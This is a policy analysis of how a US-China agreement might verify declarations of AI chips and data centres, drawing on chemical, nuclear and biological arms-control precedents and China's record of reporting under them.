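Undeclared sites are harder, as they are for chemicals. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, and the UN board writes that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced. This concentration helps much less with chips made in China. To check those, inspectors would need production records from Chinese factories or to be stationed at the gates. Gate inspections have a precedent at Votkinsk, where American inspectors spent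 13 years watching the trucks that left a Soviet missile factory.

#### Locating chips and measuring power

A chip could also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 400 km away. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer. A chip in Beijing therefore could not pass this test with a server in Singapore.

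The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. Anyone who extracted the key could use a different machine in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against this before states could rely on the method. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes these timing checks as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspections as established but invasive. Video inspections are somewhere in between.

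China may object to such devices on principle. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip maker, over alleged security risks in a chip sold to China, after American politicians had called for location tracking. China would be very unlikely to accept a device designed only by American engineers. The UN board suggests that several countries audit the hardware and software together to rule out backdoors.

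Power use can help inspectors check the size of a site. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a site with 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts. Satellite images can show substations and cooling equipment on that scale. A state that declared 20,000 chips at such a site would have to explain the difference. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power data can show what the chips are doing if the operator is trying to deceive inspectors.

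#### Checking training runs

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, which compares what a data centre's chips could have done with what its operator can prove they did. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, which is 21.6 million chip-hours, and the operator proves what 80 percent of those hours were for. That leaves 4.3 million unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs 10 million, this site could not have done it alone, but three such sites together could have. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to cover even fairly small data centres.

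The operator could prove its account by letting inspectors repeat a random part of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trust. Another option is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips, for example by giving each group of 128 chips fast internal connections and slow external ones. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

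Most of these methods are unfinished. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by Amodo, which has a commercial interest in this field, describes Amodo's pilot system for repeating logged work on Nvidia chips. It also describes a testbed at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The UN board found that expert opinion on devices attached to chips ranges from mass production within two years to impossibility.

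Protecting secrets during these checks is a separate difficulty. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. All three examined a piece of code, then ran it on private data that none of them had to reveal to the others. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough to protect commercial models, but not state secrets that the United States or China was determined to steal.

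### Chips compared with chemicals, plutonium and pathogens

The ratings in this table are rough and describe typical cases.

| | AI chips | Industrial chemicals | Plutonium | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | Thousands of chips | Tonnes | A few kilograms | A vial, because it can multiply |
| Mobility | Single servers move easily, working data centres do not | Moderate | Easy to carry, but radioactive and usually under guard | Very high |
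| Number of sites | A few very large, many small | Thousands of plants | Few | Thousands of laboratories |
| Commercial secrecy | Very high | High | Moderate | High in drug companies |
| Speed of change | Fast | Slow | Very slow | Fast in research methods |
| Visibility from outside | High for large sites | Plants visible, products not | Plants visible, stocks not | Very low |

A violator would need a much bulkier quantity of chips than of plutonium or pathogens, which makes chips easier to control in that respect. One smuggled server is of little use, while 4 kg of plutonium might be enough for a warhead. This advantage shrinks as developers get better at splitting a training run among distant sites and as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

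The chemical industry is probably the best comparison overall. Private firms own most of the sites, have trade secrets, and make products with many civilian uses. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that AI is a harder case because sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This understates the similarity, since most chemical declarations concern products like phosgene, which also have both civilian and weapons uses.

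*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a stronger version of the objection, arguing that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements any trained expert can repeat, while nobody has an equivalent for detecting whether an AI system will cause harm. For a compute declaration, the objection applies mostly to training runs, because the number of chips in a building and the power they draw are physical facts.

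A bigger difference is how fast the technology changes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months. The UN board writes that the computing power used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. An AI treaty could sort chips into classes by risk, an idea that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes from the CWC's classes of chemicals. But members would have to revise the chip classes often, and China wants member states to approve even temporary changes to chemical inspections.

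Commercial secrecy would probably cause more trouble for declarations of AI compute than it does for declarations of chemicals. Mainly a factory's competitors care how much phosgene it makes, but both competitors and foreign governments could use the number of chips an AI company owns to work out how large a model it could train next.

### What past treaties suggest about inspections

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked for patterns in earlier treaties, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. They did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students analysed the data. They sorted inspectors into those sent by the parties, those from a new organisation created by the treaty, and those from an existing organisation.

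In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with many members, international organisations did the inspecting 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the rate in two-state treaties. Inspectors from these organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and sensors, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

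All ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and similar national means of observation come from treaties between two states, as do all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend similar protection in an AI treaty with many members. Under such a treaty, China would promise not to conceal data centres from American satellites.

They propose a new organisation that would rely first on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit sites routinely or when something looked odd. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation. The automatic trigger is attractive because no CWC member has ever requested a challenge inspection. But it would be hard to negotiate, because governments would lose the protection that other states' reluctance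 to request inspections now gives them.

The findings describe past treaties but are a weaker guide to what works. They cover only 33 treaties and record which measures those treaties provided for, not whether the measures caught anyone. The high rate of remote monitoring may mostly reflect the IAEA and the test ban organisation, which need sensors because of what they monitor.

China admits inspectors from international organisations to its chemical and nuclear plants. An agreement with the United States alone would, judging by past agreements, bring American inspectors instead. Staffing an international organisation to inspect AI compute would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

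### What Chinese officials already record

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose national office also runs the chemical declaration system, already publishes statistics on computing capacity that a declaration could build on. In August 2025 it reported that, at the end of June, the country had 10.85 million standard data-centre racks and 788 exaflops of AI computing capacity, or 788 billion billion calculations a second. Both totals have almost certainly grown since.

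These totals fall far short of a declaration. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 10.85 million standard racks amount to about 27 gigawatts of capacity, but most racks hold ordinary servers. The AI figure does not show which chips are used, since 788 exaflops could come from about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or roughly 2.5 million of Huawei's weaker Ascend 910B chips. The national totals also leave out where the chips are, who owns them and how much of the time they are working.

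Officials have more detailed records behind the totals. Three kinds are especially relevant:

- **The national computing network.** In 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and other departments approved eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres. The aim was to move computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper power. Officials therefore know where much of the large-scale construction is.
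- **Energy approvals.** Planning officials review the energy use of new projects. Under rules issued in 2023, a project that would use 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity or more a year needs its own review. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, about 400 chips running all year would reach that threshold.
- **Operating licences.** Companies that sell data centre services need a telecoms licence, which gives officials a list of commercial operators. A company that uses a data centre only for its own work may not appear on it.

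Together, these records would give a decent first draft of the locations, owners and power use of large civil sites. Officials would still have to ask companies for the number and type of chips. The ministry has relevant experience from the chemical declarations, but its involvement would not guarantee openness. The atomic energy authority, which was responsible for the plutonium reports until they stopped, is also formally attached to the ministry.

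In the United States, a 2023 executive order told companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. American officials could still get much of the information from chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers, but they might need new legislation to compel a full count.

### What China might leave out, and what the United States might

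Some gaps in these records would be accidental, such as where companies had converted old buildings without a new approval, but the more important ones would be deliberate.

| What China might withhold | Why | American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used by the armed forces and security agencies | Their number and location reveal capabilities and targets | Classified computing at the Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
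| Smuggled foreign chips | The list could expose suppliers | What American agencies know about smuggling, and how |
| Chips rented abroad | Washington could cut off access | American companies' foreign sites and customers |
| Output of domestic chip factories | It shows how well sanctions work | Chip makers' unreleased designs and production plans |
| Large training runs | They reveal progress and plans | The same information about American AI companies |

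#### Military and security users

Neither government is likely to list its military chips by building. The UN board warns that even basic facts such as location and capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information, and a list of sites could also help saboteurs and hackers choose targets. Military computing is hard to exclude because it is not always separate from civilian computing. Military–civil fusion encourages the Chinese armed forces to use commercial suppliers, and the Pentagon also buys computing services from commercial cloud companies. Both countries would need a rule for data centres that serve both military and civilian customers. They could declare the total number of chips at such a site without naming the users, which would keep the count complete but leave unclear what the chips were used for.

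#### Smuggled and rented chips

Chips that reached China in breach of American export controls are an awkward case, because possessing them breaks no promise China has made. If China listed them by serial number, American investigators could compare the list with Nvidia's sales records and find out who had resold them. China could avoid this by declaring only the number of chips in each performance class, but inspectors could then no longer match chips in China with chips that left the factory, which is one of their best checks. The United States might have to choose between a more complete declaration and better evidence for its prosecutors.

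The owner may also be hard to identify. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes the uncertainty caused by a report on the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. A declaration based on legal ownership could classify such a company differently from one based on actual control.

An agreement to declare AI compute would need to specify who declares rented chips. If a firm in Shenzhen trains a model on 8,000 chips in Malaysia, a declaration of chips on Chinese territory would correctly leave them out. An agreement between the United States and China alone would not cover the run unless it required each state to report large runs by its companies abroad. If Malaysia also took part, the host and the user could both report the arrangement, much as exporters and importers both report listed chemicals.

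China now has another reason to keep quiet about these arrangements. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that will require licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule takes effect 90 days later. A Chinese list of rented capacity would show American officials where to apply it.

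#### Domestic chip production

The output of Chinese chip factories may be the most sensitive civil figure. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while it tries to build up its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying that American policy works, and the low number of orders could also mean that Chinese chips are good enough for many purposes.

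A reliable production figure would help settle that, but China might suffer either way. A low figure would suggest that the export controls were working and encourage Washington to keep them. A high one might lead Washington to restrict more of the equipment that Chinese chip factories need, or to conclude that the controls had failed and were not worth keeping. Uncertainty lets China avoid the first two outcomes, but it also gives up the chance of the third.

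China also has reasons to disclose. It already publishes large capacity totals, which advertise its progress to investors and to countries that might buy Chinese technology. An accurate declaration could stop American planners from assuming the worst about hidden data centres, and China could ask for looser export controls in exchange. The United States is ahead in chips, so it has less to gain from that part of the trade. But it knows less about China's data centres than China can learn about American ones from company announcements, local planning records and the press.

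## What the record predicts for each part of a compute declaration

China would probably declare its commercial data centres fairly well under a binding treaty with inspections, but would leave its military sites off almost any list. The forecasts below are inferences from China's conduct under the chemical, nuclear and biological arrangements. They do not appear in any source, and the percentages are rough judgements. The forecasts also assume that China has accepted the agreement, which is far from certain.

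| Part of the declaration | Closest precedent | Forecast | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data centres, under a binding, inspected and reciprocal treaty | Chemical industry | Files on time | 90% |
| | | Lists nearly all large sites | 70% |
| Commercial data centres, under a voluntary promise | Civil plutonium reports | Files at first, then stops or drops the most useful figures within ten years | 65% |
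| State laboratories, under a binding treaty | Army chemical laboratories | Lists well-known ones but leaves out some defence work | 60% |
| Military compute | Nuclear arsenal | Gives no list of sites | 95% |
| Smuggled chips | Old weapons programmes | Does not identify individual chips or suppliers | 90% |
| Visits to declared commercial sites | Chemical industry inspections | Regularly admits international inspectors to count chips | 80% |
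| Visits on suspicion to undeclared sites | Challenge inspections | None takes place in the first ten years | 85% |

### Commercial data centres

China's chemical declarations are the closest precedent, and the same ministry would probably collect the compute figures. China met all four recent OPCW deadlines, so it will probably file a compute declaration on time. It is less certain that the declaration would be complete, because nobody outside China has tested whether its chemical declaration covers every plant. However, a large data centre would be harder to leave out than a small chemical plant, because it needs an energy review and a lot of electricity, and its owner often wants customers to know about it.

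The forecast could fail because AI matters far more to national power than phosgene does. China stopped reporting its plutonium at about the time the stock began to matter, and no binding Chinese declaration is known to have become much more valuable to a rival after China agreed to make it. The American government also describes AI as a contest. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials would reasonably assume that Washington would use their figures to stay ahead.

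China would probably keep a voluntary promise to report its AI compute for less time than it kept its promise to report civil plutonium. It made the plutonium promise when its civil stock was zero, so for years it had almost nothing to hide, but its AI compute would be sensitive from the first report.

The biological reports are the best reason to doubt this forecast, because China has filed them every year since 1989 without a legal duty to do so. But China has a lot of discretion over what to include in them. If a compute form were equally vague, the ministry might also file it for decades by sending in the national totals it already publishes, and that record would mainly reflect how little the ministry had to disclose.

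### State laboratories and military sites

State laboratories fall between the commercial and military cases. China declares an army chemical institute to the OPCW and admits inspectors because the treaty specifically requires it. The forms for biology are vaguer, and the United States says China leaves out institutions that study toxins. China would therefore probably list its best-known AI institutes but leave out some of the computing they do for the armed forces.

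American sanctions could make these omissions larger. A chemical laboratory does not normally lose its suppliers when its government declares it to the OPCW, but a Chinese AI laboratory that declared 5,000 restricted chips might soon find it harder to buy more. The parties could promise not to use declarations for export controls, but it would be hard to prove that an official had learned something from a declaration rather than from an intelligence report.

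For military compute, China's silence about its nuclear arsenal is a strong precedent against declaring it, and the United States would probably also refuse to list its military sites. There is perhaps a 20 percent chance that China would give a single national total for military chips, most likely only if the Pentagon did the same. China did declare its army chemical laboratories when every other treaty member had the same duty, so equal treatment might achieve more here than the nuclear record suggests. But China could argue, as it does about warheads, that the side with fewer chips has more to lose from publishing a total.

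### Chips that China already holds

China admitted to a past chemical weapons programme. If the United States is right that China also had a biological one, China never admitted to it, perhaps because that would have meant confessing to a treaty violation. Declaring smuggled chips would be legally closer to the chemical case, since it would not mean confessing to a treaty violation, but a detailed list would expose suppliers who may still be active.

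There is perhaps a 60 percent chance that China would still include these chips in a total for each performance class if the other parties agreed not to ask where chips acquired before a certain date came from. Members of the BWC did something similar when they let newcomers begin with an imperfect report and improve it without penalty. An amnesty for smuggled chips would be much harder to get through the US Congress.

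Some errors would be innocent, because chips that passed through several resellers may be missing from official records. Even an honest estimate can be far off when nobody has counted, as happened with the declared number of Japanese shells at Haerbaling.

### Visits

China has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants for almost three decades, so it would probably admit them to declared data centres too. It would probably ask for a yearly limit on visits, and might suspend visits in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic. If the inspectors were American officials, as they probably would be under a treaty between only China and the United States, the chance of regular access would fall to about 50 percent.

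These figures cover only visits to count chips. Checking what the chips have done is harder because, as *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out, computations leave no physical traces. The paper proposes chips with a secure processor that monitors their computations and blocks any that the agreement forbids.

China has already objected to similar technology, complaining in 2025 that Nvidia's H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose publishing the whole design and requiring several parties to approve any rule change, which would answer part of that complaint. Even so, the chance that China would accept such devices in its own data centres is probably no more than 25 percent at present.

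China would probably accept a right to visit undeclared sites if the treaty gave every party the same right, because it accepted challenge inspections under the CWC. But it left such access out of its Additional Protocol, where it had a choice. Even with the right, parties might not use it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states tend not to request challenge inspections of a violator with a great power behind it, and China is a great power.

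The United States might behave differently if it believed that a hidden data centre was about to produce a decisive model. It would have a much stronger reason to demand a visit than it had over fentanyl research, and China would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

### An example with 200 sites

Suppose China has 200 large data centres, each with 10,000 chips. It declares 180 of them correctly and leaves out 20 that serve the armed forces. Inspectors then visit 30 of the 180 declared sites, chosen at random.

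The visits would be a good check on the declared sites. If nine of the 180 declarations had been seriously wrong, inspectors would have missed the problem only if all nine sites were among the 150 they did not visit. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (150/180 × 149/179 × … × 142/172) ≈ 81 percent

If 18 declarations were wrong, the chance of finding at least one would be about 97 percent. If only one were wrong, it would be 17 percent. As with chemical plants, random visits are much better at finding widespread errors than at finding a single bad site.

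More visits would do little to make up for an incomplete list. The same 30 visits would have no chance of reaching any of the 20 missing sites, and neither would visits to all 180 declared sites. Inspectors would learn of a missing site only if something at a declared one led them to it, such as a data cable or a record of transferred servers. If they could choose 30 sites at random from all 200, they would have about a 97 percent chance of reaching at least one of the 20.

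#### Checking the chip total

Suppose production and import records show deliveries of 2.1 million chips, and inspectors accept that 100,000 of these have failed or are in storage. About 2 million should then be in use, but China has declared only 1.8 million. The 20 sites contain the missing 200,000.

This check works only if the records are accurate and complete. If the delivery figure could be wrong by 10 percent, the error could be as large as 210,000 chips, which is more than the gap. The check would also fail if the 20 sites used smuggled chips or chips from an undeclared factory. Recorded deliveries would then be 1.9 million, and subtracting the 100,000 would give the 1.8 million that China declared.

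#### Checking electricity

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 20 sites would need 280 megawatts. That is less than half a percent of the capacity of China's nuclear power plants alone, so nobody would notice it in national electricity statistics.

Local records are more promising. Each site would use about 123 million kilowatt-hours a year, roughly 25 times the amount at which a new project in China needs its own energy review. If a substation supplied 60 megawatts and its listed customers used 46, inspectors could ask who used the other 14. But inspectors would need China to share these records, and China could remove military customers first.

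The two checks would justify a formal question, but they wouldn't prove that the missing chips were military. China could answer by adding one line to its declaration saying that 200,000 chips were in military use at undisclosed locations. The total would then balance, and the addresses would stay secret. Whether leaving out the 20 sites was a violation would depend on whether the agreement covered military compute.

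### What this implies for the design of an agreement

The most important choice is to make the declaration legally binding. The two yearly reports that China is known to have stopped, on plutonium and on arms transfers, were voluntary. The second most important is to check national totals as well as individual sites. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) blames the BWC's reliance on self-reporting for its failure to detect the secret Soviet programme, which defectors exposed.

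The plutonium guidelines have no equivalent of the OPCW's published record of which states met each deadline, and China has faced no known penalty for eight missing reports. A compute treaty could set a deadline for each declaration, require a reply even from states with nothing new to report, and publish a list of the states that had filed.

The treaty should also say what happens when a state misses a deadline. A state that was 30 days late might have to explain itself to the other members, and one that was 90 days late might have to accept extra visits. Daley argues that the parties should agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach, with consequences that increase in steps up to the loss of market access. The response has to be quick, because discovering a forbidden training run gives little warning once someone has copied the finished model.

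For the same reason, a yearly declaration may be too infrequent. Nuclear inspectors can time their visits by how long a state would need to make material for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that nobody can make a similar estimate for AI. Quarterly figures for the largest sites would be a reasonable compromise, since their owners have to keep track of such expensive equipment anyway.

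Penalties work better if membership brings benefits that a state could lose. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA and the OPCW help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry. For China, the obvious benefit would be easier access to foreign chips, which is what many American officials least want to offer.

A compute treaty could start small, perhaps with the largest commercial data centres. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards began with research reactors, and Washington and Moscow inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. But the proposals China made on chemical inspections in 2023 suggest that it would resist stricter rules later, so it would be safer for the original text to set the date of each expansion.

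### Chinese views on verifying AI agreements

Chinese leaders support international rules for AI in general terms. In July 2026 Xi called for "technological monitoring" and early warning systems to keep AI under human control (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). MIRI wants an international halt and chose the statements it collected because they were encouraging. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026), but neither he nor Xi offered to admit inspectors.

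China's 2025 white paper on arms control supports an "internationally verifiable" ban on producing nuclear material for weapons and an "effective verification mechanism" for biological weapons. Its section on military AI calls for human control, international law and a governance framework open to all countries, but does not mention verification. China may not have settled its position on this newer subject. The white paper also rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules written by groups of countries, so China would be likely to object to a treaty that American allies had drafted among themselves. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) concludes that Beijing now wants to shape the rules in such fields.

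Scholars have gone further than officials. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that states agreed to arms control in the Cold War without first trusting each other, and should do the same for AI. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) wants verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", and to allow for the possibility that states may try to evade it. The proposal includes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, which outsiders could check without seeing the model. It covers the testing and monitoring of models, but not counting chips or visiting data centres. Dong also expects governments to keep arguing about where to draw red lines and who supplies the test data.

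Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more concerned with who writes the rules. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, quotes Cai as saying China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Cai supports exchanging incident reports and methods of testing models, but warns against treating civilian AI and cloud services as security matters in general. A compute declaration would have to cover cloud services, so this warning would probably apply to it.

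Other Chinese proposals avoid inspection. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, recommends that the two countries consider promising not to attack AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks, and banning nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles. The ban might be verifiable, but the promise not to attack would be very hard to check before someone broke it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting with emergency contact points and a joint technical working group, and concedes that Beijing has not published a clear agenda for the talks.

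### Would either government accept these terms?

All these forecasts apply only if China joins an agreement, which it might refuse to do. The US Defense Department thinks Beijing has "no appetite" for arms control talks, according to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join an AI agreement only if its leaders think it will give them an advantage. That is probably true, but most governments judge treaties in much the same way.

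The objection is strongest for the terms that would be most useful. China has more reason to refuse a declared military total, local electricity records and visits on suspicion than to refuse a list of commercial sites. Negotiators could end up with a treaty that China follows well because it leaves out the difficult terms.

The United States might refuse first, because by most accounts it is ahead, and Daley warns that a leader has little to gain from giving notice of its training runs. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the BWC because it might expose companies' secrets, and AI companies have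 at least as much to protect.

Timing has not helped either. In September, Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before their talks, but the US Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

There is perhaps a 10 percent chance that both countries will accept a binding compute declaration with equal inspections by the end of 2031. A serious AI accident could quickly raise that chance. A declaration would be a much smaller step than the agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Such limits would also give both countries a stronger reason to hide chips, because they could not freely use the chips they declared.
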